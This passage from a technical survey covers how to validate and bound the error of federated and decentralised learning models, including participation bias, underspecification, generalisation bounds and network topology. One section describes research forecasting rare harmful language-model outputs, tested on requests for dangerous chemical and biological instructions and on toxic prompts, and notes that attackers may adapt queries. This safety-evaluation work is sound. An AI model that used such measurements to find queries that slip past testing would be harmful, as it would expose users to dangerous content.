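The rise in clicks per suggestion was fairly close to the forecast. But at the moderate setting, the model lost 23% of useful clicks, compared with a forecast of 11%.

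The researchers offer several possible explanations. Only phones with at least 2 GB of memory took part in training, while the release went to all phones. Training also required charging and an unmetered network, and a round could close when 80% of its phones had reported, which favours fast phones with stable connections. The researchers also mention changes that happened between training and release, but they did not test these explanations separately, so nobody knows how much of the difference came from which phones took part. Which phones took part did matter, according to the training records. The model's loss was higher during the North American day, when few phones were available. Those phones were an unusual group, including older ones that needed frequent charging and many in India set to American English.

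If agents differ only in how often they take part, a server can correct for the difference. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation*, showed that making agents wait a minimum number of rounds before taking part again reduces the bias in training. They also designed an algorithm that converges to the unbiased solution without knowing in advance how often each agent is available. A server can similarly correct validation results by giving more weight to agents that rarely respond, but no weighting can account for agents that never respond.

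Kuo and colleagues tested an extreme case in which agents were more likely to take part in validation the better the model worked for them. On CIFAR-10, when each score came from only a few agents, the chosen models could have error rates of 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. Several models did badly overall but made no mistakes for a few agents. The agents in this dataset have very uneven mixes of labels, so a model that labels every image a cat could score perfectly on the data of an agent that has only cat images.

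Even with every agent included, an average can hide poor results for some of them. In a handwriting task with ideal participation, Yang, Wang and colleagues found an average accuracy of 82.1%, but a tenth of the agents had 61.1% or less. Some of this spread is chance, because each agent had only about 40 test records. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 6 points between agents, but the actual figure was 14.6. A method designed to help the worst-served agents raised the 10th percentile to 64.7% but left the average about the same, so the average alone would not show the improvement.

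### Models that tie in validation and differ in use

Even if the validation data are plentiful and come from a random sample of agents, two models can get the same score for different reasons. One may recognise a disease by the shape of a lesion, and the other by a texture that correlates with the disease in images from the cameras used so far. Validation cannot distinguish the two models as long as the cameras stay the same.

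D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when the models behave differently on other data. To test for it, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. They then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, on distorted versions of the same photographs, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings:

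| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Distribution shift caused the fall in average accuracy, which affects all the models, while underspecification caused the increased spread. The models differed over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their accuracies on pixelated images were normally distributed, the best and worst of the 50 would be about 11 points apart. Validation scores were almost useless for predicting which models would do better, because the correlations between accuracy on ordinary and distorted images were weak and statistically compatible with zero. More validation records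 of the same kind would not have helped, because the models really were about equally good on ordinary photographs.

Larger models with more pretraining were much more accurate on the distorted images, but their accuracy on some of these images still varied far more than on ordinary photographs. D'Amour and colleagues also found greater variation than usual when they tested ten models for diabetic eye disease on images from a type of camera absent from training. They advise adding stress tests, which check a model on data chosen to represent conditions it may meet in use. For a federation, these data could include images from equipment that no participating hospital owns.

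*Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) adapts these ideas to agents with separate data by defining three sets of nearly equally good models. One contains models that do well across all agents together, one contains models that do well for at least a given share of the agents, and one contains models that do well for a particular agent. An agent can then choose a model that suits its own data from among those with similar overall scores. But the sets depend on data that the agents already hold, so they cannot show how the models will behave under new conditions.

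### Failures too rare to appear in a test

If a model passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses, at 95% confidence. A model with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 trials, since (1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05. In general, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials, so showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million trials without a failure. It takes even more if the trials come from only a few agents.

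*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each trial. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer, which the paper calls the elicitation probability. This probability can be measured or calculated even when it is one in a million, so it shows how close the model came to failing even when a test produced no failures.

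The method extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in the test. It converts each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If these points lie close to a straight line, extending the line gives the score that one query in 10,000 or 100,000 will reach.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. For queries that are ten times rarer, the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. A straight line on the plot means that the same factor applies to each further tenfold step. One query in 10,000 should then reach 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should reach 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. Many small probabilities also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a probability of only 0.001%, the chance of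 at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the highest among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The absolute error averaged less than 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny.

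The forecast assumes that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test it under distribution shift, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They checked it only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, and nobody has verified an extrapolation to billions of queries.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later applied the forecast to toxic messages that users had sent to chatbots, predicting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, and in one example it was off by a factor of about 60.

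Their analysis divides the forecast's error into three parts. Chance variation in the top scores affects every model and usually makes the forecast too high, which is the safer direction. If the points follow a curve instead of a straight line, the error can go either way. The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of query that appears in deployment but not in the test, because it makes the forecast too low and can't be detected from the test scores. This is a serious concern for agents with local data because a kind of query that is rare overall may be concentrated among a few agents that did not take part in validation.

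Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model, instead of changing the forecast, so that a line through the scores of a small test set predicts the highest scores in a larger one. In a game where a language model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, while correcting the forecasts afterwards reduced it by a factor of less than 6. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of messages. The method needs scores from many queries during training, including the rare kinds, so it does not help with kinds of failure that nobody thought to include. They trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

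*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) avoids extrapolation by making failures more common. The method alters the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and reweights them to estimate how often the original model would give a harmful answer. This takes far fewer samples than testing the original model directly. But each estimate applies to a single query, so a team still needs to know which queries its users will send.

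## Bounds on the error for participating and unseen agents

Most proofs about federated learning bound only the out-of-sample gap, so they do not apply to agents that took no part in training. *Generalization Bounds for Federated Learning* (Hu, Li and Liu, 2023) covers unseen agents too. It assumes the two-level sampling described earlier, which draws K agents from a meta-distribution and n records from each agent. In its decomposition, the error for unseen agents is at most the generalisation error for participating agents plus a gap that comes from sampling the agents.

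### How fast the limits fall

Hu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the limit for unseen agents is of the order of

1/(Kn) + 1/K.

"Of the order of" means that the formula leaves out constant factors. It cannot give an error rate, but it does describe how the limit falls as K and n grow. More records per agent reduce only the first term, so even with unlimited records 1/K remains. For losses without an upper limit, Hu and colleagues prove the slower rate 1/√(Kn) + 1/√K. Because of the missing constants, only comparisons within a column of this table are meaningful:

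| Agents | Records per agent | Slow rate | Fast rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.146 | 0.0200 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 0.142 | 0.0200 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.049 | 0.0020 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.019 | 0.0002 |

Collecting a hundred times as many records from the same 50 agents hardly changes either value. Spreading the original 50,000 records over 5,000 agents divides the slow rate by about 8 and the fast rate by about 90.

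The fast rate is possible when there is little noise. Halving the standard error of an error rate normally takes four times as many trials. But when a model never fails in its trials, the upper limit on its error rate is about three divided by the number of trials, as explained earlier, so doubling the number of trials halves the limit.

The conditions for the fast rate exclude noisier problems. As Wang and colleagues summarise them, the loss must be Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at most in proportion to a change in the model. The Bernstein condition requires that a model whose expected risk is close to the best possible also has losses close to the best model's on most records. A third condition limits the uniform entropy of the available models, which measures their variety by how many are needed for every model to be close to one of them. A neural network with millions of parameters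 can represent a very wide variety of models, so the missing constant may be very large.

The slower rate matters because the usual training loss for classifiers, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer, grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Hu and colleagues still require very large losses to be rare.

### Twins and coin tosses

Wang and colleagues use the coin tosses described earlier, which decide whether an agent or its twin takes part in training, to derive a bound with explicit constants. Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced this approach for a single dataset in 2020, and Wang and colleagues added a second level for agents.

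Each agent in the K pairs has n pairs of records, and a coin flip for each pair of records determines which one the agent would train on. With K = 50 and n = 1,000, there are 100 agents and 200,000 records, 50,000 of which are used for training. The 50 agent coins determine who participates, and 50,000 record coins determine which of the participants' records are used. The other record coins have no effect because they belong to agents that don't participate.

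Let g be the loss on a new record from the unused twin minus the loss on a new record from the used one. The average of g is the participation gap. Now suppose that someone has both twins' data and the finished model but doesn't know how the coin landed. If the model contains no information about the toss, it cannot favour the used twin, and g must average zero. If it contains I nats of information, an inequality by Donsker and Varadhan gives, for every positive number t,

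t × (average of g) ≤ I + ln(average of e^(tg′)).

Here g′ is the same difference with a fresh toss in place of the real one. The fresh toss has no connection to the model, so g′ averages zero. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then g′ lies between −1 and 1, and a result known as Hoeffding's lemma limits the logarithm to t²/2. Dividing by t gives

average of g ≤ I/t + t/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2I), where it equals √(2I). The same steps for a record coin limit the out-of-sample gap. Combining all the coins gives the bound

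average gap ≤ √(2I(W;V|Z̃,U)/K) + √(2I(W;U|Z̃,V)/(Kn)).

The gap on the left is the expected risk over the meta-distribution minus the empirical risk on the training data, averaged over all the draws, tosses and chance elements of training. The bound limits its size in both directions. The symbols on the right have these meanings:

- W is the finished model with all its parameters.
- V is the list of agent coins and U the list of record coins.
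- Z̃ is the full collection of records, used and unused, from both twins of every pair.
- I(W;V|Z̃,U) is the conditional mutual information between W and V. It measures how much the model reduces the uncertainty about the agent coins for someone who already knows Z̃ and U.
- I(W;U|Z̃,V) is the corresponding quantity for the record coins, for someone who already knows Z̃ and V.
- K is the number of participating agents and n the number of training records from each.

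If all agents have the same local distribution, the first term is zero, because the trained model then gives no evidence of which agent in each pair took part in training.

### When the bound becomes vacuous

If the model reveals every agent coin, each coin contributes ln 2 nats, so I(W;V|Z̃,U) equals K ln 2. The K then cancels, and the first term is √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, the vacuous value given earlier.

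This can easily happen when training is deterministic. The twins' data will normally lead to slightly different parameters, so anyone who knew all the data and the training procedure could try both and see which result matched. That would fully reveal the coin's outcome, even if the two models made identical predictions.

Much less information is enough to weaken the bound. If a model reveals one agent's coin out of 50 and nothing about the others, the first term is √(2 ln 2/50), or about 17 percentage points. With one coin out of 5,000, it is about 1.7 points. Wang and colleagues treat the total information as constant when they describe the bound as falling with 1/√K, though they expect it to fall faster in practice. If the model instead contains a fixed amount of information about each coin, the total grows with K and the bound does not fall.

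The bound also limits only an average over many repetitions, but a team has only one group of agents and one model. Wang and colleagues therefore prove a second version that holds with a chosen probability. Its first term is at least √(2 ln(√K/δ)/(K − 1)), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 50 agents and δ = 5%, this term is 45 points even for a model that contains no information about the coins. Getting it below 5 points takes about 6,000 agents. The limit is so high because it must hold for any population, even one in which the model is always right for half of the agents and always wrong for the rest. The hospitals in the earlier example differed far less, and a test on 50 of them had a standard error of only 0.95 points.

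### What privacy guarantees contribute

The privacy guarantees described earlier, known as differential privacy, should also limit what a model contains about the coins. For a training procedure with privacy strength ε, Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the first term of

√(2 min(ε, ε(e^ε − 1))/K).

At ε = 1 with 50 agents, this limit is 20 points. The corresponding limit on the second term has n in place of K, which gives 4.5 points for 1,000 records.

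Wang and colleagues define privacy by the effect of changing a single record, but their proof applies the same ε to any two datasets, however different. Swapping an agent for its twin changes 1,000 records, so a single-record guarantee allows the probability of a model to change by a factor of e^(1,000ε) instead of e^ε. The division by K therefore requires a much stronger guarantee than the definition provides.

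Some systems do protect an agent's whole contribution, and for these a direct argument works. Swapping one agent for its twin then changes the probability of any model by a factor of at most e^ε. Such a change can alter the average of a loss between 0 and 1 by at most

(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

This limits the participation gap to 46 points at ε = 1 and 5 points at ε = 0.1, regardless of the number of agents. The privacy bound by Filatrella and colleagues does not fall with the number of agents either. More agents can still help indirectly, because each one has less influence on the average, so the same amount of added noise gives a smaller ε.

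### Testing the bound on images

It is hard to estimate how much information hundreds of thousands of parameters contain about a coin, so Wang and colleagues replaced the model with its losses in their experiments. A loss depends on the coin only through the model and the data, so it cannot contain more information about the coin than the model does. The resulting "square-root bound" is easier to compute and tighter.

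The CIFAR-100 results reported earlier show roughly how tight the bound can be. Accuracy was 57.2% on new records from participating agents and 54.2% on records from unseen ones, a participation gap of 3.0 points. If the outcomes for two twins are independent, the model is right for exactly one of them 49% of the time, and in 53% of those cases it is right for the used twin. This gives about 0.0009 nats per coin and a bound of 4.3 points. For the drop from 99.8% on the training data to 57.2%, the same calculation gives about 0.29 nats per coin and a bound of 76 points, compared with an actual gap of 42.6 points.

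Wang and colleagues also tested a "fast-rate bound" without square roots. If the training error is zero and the losses contain 0.001 nats of information about each coin, the bound limits the error on unseen agents to about 1 point, compared with 9 points for the square-root version. But it also multiplies the training error by a factor greater than 1, which cancels the advantage when a model fits its training data badly.

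Wang and colleagues ran federated averaging 720 times, for 300 rounds each, with five passes through each agent's data per round. They used the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of CIFAR-10. They sorted the images by label and gave each agent two blocks, so most agents had only two classes. They varied the number of participating agents from 10 to 50 and the number of records per agent from 10 to 250, with as many unseen agents as participating ones.

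Both bounds stayed below 1 in every setting, and Wang and colleagues describe them as very close to the measured gap. The fast-rate bound was much better on MNIST, where the training error was small. On CIFAR-10, where the small network still made many mistakes on its training data, the square-root bound was better in most settings.

Each setting used only three draws of the agent coins, so the estimates for these coins rest on little data. A coin has a one-in-four chance of landing the same way all three times, and the estimated information about it is then zero regardless of the model. The results also do not show that the original bound, which uses the full model W, would have been non-vacuous.

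Computing either bound requires losses on records from the unused twins, which are unseen agents, so participating agents cannot compute one locally and present it as a certificate. A team that has these records can measure the participation gap directly. Wang and colleagues note that such an estimate is unbiased, so it is a more useful forecast than an upper limit. The bounds are more useful for explaining when gaps arise.

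### More levels and a different distance

Filatrella and colleagues extend the construction to any number of levels, such as regions, hospitals and patients. Every region, hospital and patient gets a twin and a coin. The highest levels usually matter most, because one toss for a region replaces all its hospitals and patients at once.

They also replace information with the Wasserstein distance. To turn one probability distribution into another, one has to move some of the probability, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that this requires. Suppose that swapping an agent changes each parameter only in the sixth decimal place. The parameters may still give the coin away, which makes the information bound vacuous, but the Wasserstein distance between the possible models is tiny. The bound is

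gap ≤ 2L × (sum over levels of the average Wasserstein distance),

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance between models. At each level, the distance is between the distribution of trained models when the coin is known and the distribution when it is not.

This works for losses that change gradually, but the error rate can jump, because a tiny parameter change may turn a right answer into a wrong one. For losses that jump, Filatrella and colleagues treat any two different models as equally far apart, and the result then implies the information bound of Wang and colleagues. Their proof also assumes that every region has the same number of hospitals and every hospital the same number of patients.

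In the Gaussian location model, where the exact gap is known, the new bound is too large by a factor of about √2 with one level. If several levels have equal variances, the factor grows with the square root of the number of levels, to 2 for two levels and 2.8 for four. The bound falls correctly as the number of records grows.

### Averaging and communication

The proofs so far treat training as a black box. Averaging can give stronger results, because each of K agents contributes only 1/K of the final model. For squared distance and related losses, Wang and colleagues show that after a single round of averaging

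participation gap = (average gap of the local models)/K.

A local model's gap is the difference between its loss on a new agent and its loss on new records from its own agent. If 50 local models have an average gap of 20 units, the averaged model has a gap of 0.4. But this result requires the model and a record to have the same number of coordinates, as when the model is an estimated mean, so it does not cover an ordinary neural network.

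*Improved Generalization Bounds for Communication Efficient Federated Learning* (Gholami and Seferoglu, 2024) relates the bound for a single round to how well each agent's local training generalises and how much the agents differ, and the bound for several rounds to the number of local updates. Building on this method, Wang and colleagues show that the out-of-sample gap shrinks even faster for losses with a single, well-defined minimum. They could not easily extend this result to the participation gap, because that would require each agent to have a model that also fits all its unseen data perfectly.

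Limiting how many bits an agent sends also limits what the server can learn about its records. Barnes, Dytso and Poor derived such a bound in 2022, and Wang and colleagues extended it to unseen agents. The limit rarely matters for neural networks. An agent with 1,000 records has 1,000 record coins, which carry at most 1,000 bits, so the limit helps only if the agent sends fewer bits than that. The network in the MNIST experiment has about 170,000 parameters, or 5.4 million bits at 32 bits each.

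How often agents communicate also matters. In *Lessons from Generalization Error Analysis of Federated Learning*, Sefidgaran, Chor and colleagues (2024) keep each agent's total amount of training data fixed and divide it among the rounds. An agent with 1,000 records would use all of them in a single round, or 100 in each of ten rounds. Some of their bounds are PAC-Bayes bounds, which measure how far training moves the model from a distribution chosen in advance. The bounds allow some agents to overfit, provided that the others keep the total within limits.

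More frequent communication can sometimes increase the generalisation error, but that alone is not a reason to communicate less. Suppose that one round gives an error rate of 12% on training data and 14% on new data, while ten rounds give 4% and 9%. The generalisation error grows from 2 to 5 points, but the model makes fewer mistakes on new data. The analysis covers only participating agents, so it does not establish how often they should communicate if other agents will use the model.

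### Does heterogeneity raise or lower the error?

Researchers disagree about what happens when agents differ more from each other. In *Data Heterogeneity-Aware Client Selection for Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove a bound that tightens as the local distributions approach the global one. They assume that training is stable, meaning that replacing one record changes the loss on any other record only slightly. In *Rethinking the Personalized Relaxed Initialization in the Federated Learning*, Shen, Sun and Tao (2026) find that drift between the agents' local models during training mainly raises the bound on the generalisation error and has little effect on how well the model fits the training data.

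Kavian, Chor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025. According to Filatrella and colleagues, they showed that the generalisation error is lower for more heterogeneous agents when a server averages the local models.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Yang, Zhu and colleagues compare the training data with the whole population, so their error includes the participation gap. Filatrella and colleagues recover the bound of Kavian and colleagues from their own by treating the participating agents as fixed, which leaves only the out-of-sample gap.

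The Gaussian location model shows how both can be right. With 50 agents, 10 records per agent and a variance of 1 within each agent, raising the variance between agents from 0 to 3 halves the out-of-sample gap, from 0.0016 to 0.0008, but raises the participation gap from 0 to 0.024. The expected loss on unseen agents doubles, from 0.80 to 1.61. These figures use absolute distance as the loss. With squared distance, the out-of-sample gap would not change, so the effect of variance between agents also depends on the loss function.

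Differences in definition do not explain all of the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues cite an earlier stability analysis that also concerns participating agents but found that heterogeneity increases the error. The analyses make different assumptions about the loss and the training procedure. Where they prove only upper limits, a higher limit does not necessarily mean a higher error. The dispute matters less for a forecast than it may seem, because a team needs to know the expected risk, which in the Gaussian example rises even as the out-of-sample gap falls.

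### A small gap with a high risk

A model with no gap can still be useless. Suppose half of the agents label certain messages "urgent", the other half label the same messages "not urgent", and the model's input doesn't show which kind of agent it is serving. With 25 agents of each kind in training, every model is wrong half the time on the training data, on new records, and, on average, for unseen agents, so all the gaps are zero.

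A model that ignores its training data contains no information about any coin, so the bound of Wang and colleagues is correctly zero. But if the model guesses at random among ten equally common classes, it will be wrong 90% of the time.

To find out how good a model is, one therefore needs its training risk as well as the gap. Shen and colleagues split the expected risk further, which gives

expected risk = generalisation error + optimisation error + lowest achievable training risk.

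The optimisation error is the difference between the training risk that the model achieved and the lowest that any model of its kind could achieve. This lowest achievable risk should be small, possibly zero, if a model can fit the data, but not when agents contradict each other. For example, a generalisation error of 2 points, an optimisation error of 3 points and a lowest achievable training risk of 25% add up to an expected risk of 30%, and no improvement in training or sampling could bring it below about 25%.

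Wang and colleagues also show that their bound limits how much worse a model is than the best one for the whole population, but only if training reaches the lowest possible empirical risk, which neural network training does not guarantee. Even the best single model may perform poorly for agents that need different answers.

### The shared meta-distribution

All these bounds for unseen agents assume that the agents in deployment come from the same meta-distribution as those in training. Yuan and colleagues consider this reasonable when there are many agents, as with phones. They add that it makes the problem easier, because the training data then contain samples from the population on which the model will be tested. The assumption is harder to justify when the agents are few and were not sampled at random, such as six hospitals that joined a project because their directors knew each other.

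The coin argument fails without it. Suppose one twin is a phone with too little memory to train and the other is a newer model. The coin then always selects the newer phone. Because the result is known in advance, the finished model adds no information about it, and the formula gives a gap of zero for that pair. Yet the model may do much worse on the older phone. The proof relies on a fair coin to make g′ average zero, and with this coin g′ does not average zero.

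Recruiting more agents in the same way does not bring in the excluded phones, so the bound can approach zero while the extra errors on those phones remain. Bounding these errors requires a separate assumption about how much the two populations differ.

Agents must also be independent draws. The 50 hospitals in the earlier example are not, because they are grouped in five regions. The slow rate gives 1/√50, or 0.14, for 50 independent agents, but 1/√5, or 0.45, for five independent regions. The framework of Filatrella and colleagues can include regions as a separate level, though it still assumes that they are a random sample. If a project chose the five regions because their hospitals had good computer systems, the bound does not cover the rest of the country.

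## Bounds for agents that learn only from their neighbours

A group of robots may have no server to average their models, and each may be in radio range of only a few others. They can still train together by decentralised stochastic gradient descent (decentralised SGD). In each round, an agent picks one of its records at random and computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that record rises fastest. It then averages its parameters with its neighbours' and takes a small step against the gradient:

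new model of agent k = Σⱼ Pₖⱼθⱼ − ηgₖ.

Here θⱼ is agent j's current model, Pₖⱼ is the weight that agent k gives it, η is the step size, and gₖ is the gradient at agent k's own current model. An agent can compute this gradient while it waits for its neighbours' models. In another version of the algorithm, all agents take their steps first and then average the resulting models.

### How fast a network agrees

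The weights form the mixing matrix P. Unlinked agents give each other weight 0, and in most analyses every row and column adds up to 1, so averaging doesn't change the mean over all agents. The largest eigenvalue of P is 1, and the second-largest in absolute value, λ, determines how quickly disagreement disappears. Sun, Li and Wang (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of the Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use the standard result that r rounds of averaging shrink disagreement to at most λ^r times its original size.

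Suppose the agents form a ring, and each gives weight 1/3 to itself and to each of its two neighbours. With K ≥ 4 agents, λ = 1/3 + (2/3)cos(2π/K).

| Network | λ | 1 − λ | Rounds to shrink disagreement tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of 10 | 0.873 | 0.127 | 17 |
| Ring of 100 | 0.9987 | 0.0013 | 1,750 |
| All agents linked, equal weights | 0 | 1 | 1 (full agreement) |

The difference 1 − λ is the spectral gap, which *Stability and Generalization for Decentralized Markov SGD* (2026) describes as a key measure of how efficiently information mixes. On a ring, the gap shrinks with the square of the number of agents, so ten times as many agents need about a hundred times as many rounds of averaging to mix information. Agents can also average several times per gradient step, as *Unveiling the Power of Multiple Gossip Steps* (2025) analyses. With 17 rounds of averaging per step, the ring of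 10 would have an effective λ of about 0.1.

### Algorithmic stability

Algorithmic stability measures how much a trained model changes when one training record is replaced with a new one from the same local distribution and the training is repeated. The retrained model was not trained on the original record, so its loss on that record is a fair test of its performance on new data. The original model's loss on the same record is part of its training loss. Averaged over all records and over the randomness in the data and training, the difference between these two losses equals the generalisation error, which is the expected risk minus the empirical risk. If replacing a record changes the loss by at most 0.02 on average, the generalisation error is also at most 0.02.

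For decentralised SGD, the argument is short if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), its slope changes gradually, and it changes by at most L per unit of distance between models. Compare training runs with and without the replacement:

- When both runs use the same record, a sufficiently small step does not push their models further apart.
- An agent with n records picks the replaced one with probability 1/n per round, and the step can then separate the models by at most 2ηL.
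- Averaging spreads this separation over the network. Over all the places where the replaced record could be, each of the K agents receives 1/K of it on average.

After T rounds, the models are on average at most 2ηLT/(Kn) apart, so

generalisation error ≤ 2L²ηT/(Kn).

With 10 agents holding 1,000 records each, L = 1, η = 0.01 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.02, or 2 points. It does not depend on λ.

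### The dispute over the network's shape

*Graph-Dependent Implicit Regularisation for Distributed Stochastic Subgradient Descent* (Richards and Rebeschini, 2018) proved this bound for agents that take their steps before averaging. It assumed a convex loss and the same data distribution for every agent.

Sun, Li and Wang analysed the version in which agents average and compute gradients in parallel, and concluded that decentralisation makes training less stable. For convex losses and constant steps, their bound has an extra term of about 4L²(1 + ηL)ηT/(1 − λ). On the ring of 10, with the values above, this term exceeds 3,000, so the bound is vacuous for any loss between 0 and 1. Adding records does not reduce the term, because it does not contain n.

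They also trained pairs of models on overlapping datasets, using six networks of 10 agents, and compared the losses. In a regression that predicted body fat, the fully connected network gave the smallest difference in loss. But training on the ring diverged at the step sizes they used, so the comparison between networks partly reflects failed training. The paired datasets also differed in many records, and the experiment did not measure the generalisation error itself.

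Zhu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Topology-aware Generalization of Decentralized SGD*, derived a bound that also covers neural networks. For smooth losses it is of the order of 1/(Kn) + 1/K + λ², plus a term that is small when training fits the data well. It stays finite as λ approaches 1, and Zhu and colleagues call it non-vacuous. However, λ² is 0.76 on the ring of 10 and 0.997 on the ring of 100, and without the constants nobody can tell whether the bound is below the largest possible loss. The proof also assumes that replacing one record changes the parameters by normally distributed amounts, which Zhu and colleagues checked on the last layers of 30 networks trained on handwritten digits.

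Their experiments offer better evidence that the shape of the network can matter. They trained two types of image classifier on three datasets with 32 or 64 agents and measured validation loss minus training loss. In the larger networks, this difference was greatest on rings, smaller on grids, and smallest when each agent was linked to all the others or to agents at exponentially growing distances. Zhu and colleagues argue that this contradicts the bound of Richards and Rebeschini, but that bound is only an upper limit, so the difference can vary between networks without exceeding it. The bound also covers convex losses, and the losses of neural networks are not convex.

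Le Bars, Bellet and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Stability and Generalization Guarantees of the Decentralized SGD Algorithm*, showed that the extra term for convex losses came from the method of proof. Sun, Li and Wang had bounded the distance between the agents' models and their mean, and this distance is large on a poorly connected network. Le Bars and colleagues avoided this step and recovered the bound 2L²ηT/(Kn) for parallel updates, even for agents with different local distributions. The step size must be at most 2/β times the smallest weight any agent gives itself, where β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. On the ring, this maximum is a third of the usual limit.

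They also found an error in Sun, Li and Wang's proof for non-convex losses, where one term should be divided by the number of records held by a single agent, not by all agents together. Their own bound for non-convex losses does not depend on the network, but it can easily be vacuous. With L = 1, 10 agents, 1,000 records each, 10,000 rounds and step sizes proportional to 1/t, the bound is about 9 points if β = 1 and over 400 points if β = 10.

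### When the shape matters again

These bounds assume the largest possible gradient in every round, although gradients usually shrink as a model fits its data. Le Bars and colleagues therefore derived a second bound for convex losses that accounts for the progress of training. It includes a network-dependent constant that is 0 if no agents are linked and 1 if all are linked with equal weights. The same formula gives about 2.6 for the ring of 10, so the bound does not always improve as links become sparser.

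In an experiment to test this, 20 agents trained a simple classifier on artificial data, with 150 runs for each of four networks. With one record per agent, which removes the randomness of picking a record, the generalisation error was smallest when the agents did not communicate. With ten records per agent, the choice of network had less effect on the error.

Isolated agents did well because the generalisation error here compares an agent's expected risk with the average loss on all participants' training records, and an isolated agent has not trained on 19 out of 20 of them. If its model makes no mistakes on its own records and is wrong on 20% of new ones, its error rate on all the training records is about 19%, so its generalisation error is only 1 point. But the agent can measure its error rate only on its own records, so it would underestimate its error rate on new ones by 20 points.

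Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) derive a bound for this second comparison in *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD*. The bound replaces the factor 1/K with the weight that an agent's past steps still have in its final model. Without links this weight stays at 1, and the convex example gives a bound of 20 points. On the ring of 10 the weight falls towards 1/10 as each step spreads, and the bound is about 2 points. Links can therefore make an agent's own training error a better guide to its performance in deployment, even though the bound for all participants' records is the same 2 points with or without links.

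Links also help the agents fit their joint data. Richards and Rebeschini show that, with step sizes suited to the network, about Kn/(1 − λ) rounds are enough to bring the expected risk within the order of 1/√(Kn) of the best possible, as in pooled training. With 1,000 records per agent, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 79,000 rounds for the ring of 10 and 76 million for the ring of 100.

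This may be too pessimistic if the agents' data are nearly alike. *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* (2026) finds that the speed of training then depends on the average of λᵢ²/(1 − λᵢ²) over all eigenvalues λᵢ of the mixing matrix except the largest. For the ring of 100, this average is about 12, whereas using λ alone in the same expression would give 379.

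The network's shape can matter for another reason if some links work in only one direction, because some agents' data may then count more than others'. *Stability and Generalization of Push-Sum Based Decentralized Optimization over Directed Graphs* (2026) studies a method that corrects this imbalance and derives bounds that depend on both the imbalance and the spectral gap.

### From averages to high probability

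Most of these bounds hold only on average over many repetitions of training. Markov's inequality turns an average bound into one that holds with probability 1 − δ, but multiplies it by 1/δ. Wang, Luo and colleagues replace this factor with ln(1/δ), apart from constants and a further logarithm of the number of records. For a 5% chance that the bound fails, the factor drops from 20 to about 3, and for a 0.1% chance it drops from 1,000 to about 7.

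They also claim that their bound for convex losses falls as 1/√(Kn) if η = 1/√T and T = Kn. This does not follow from the bound, which contains the term 4√2L²η²βT/(1 − λ). With these settings η²T is 1, so the term stays the same however many records there are. On the ring of 10 with L = β = 1, it is about 44. Smaller steps would reduce it but also slow training. The improvement from 1/δ to ln(1/δ) does not depend on the choice of η and T.

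### The averaged model and the deployed models

The bounds of Sun, Li and Wang, those of Zhu and colleagues, and the main results of Wang, Luo and colleagues apply to the average of all the agents' final models. Agents on a ring never compute this average during training, and each may deploy its own model instead. Le Bars and colleagues bound the error of the agents' own models. Richards and Rebeschini do too, but their full result averages each agent's model over the rounds.

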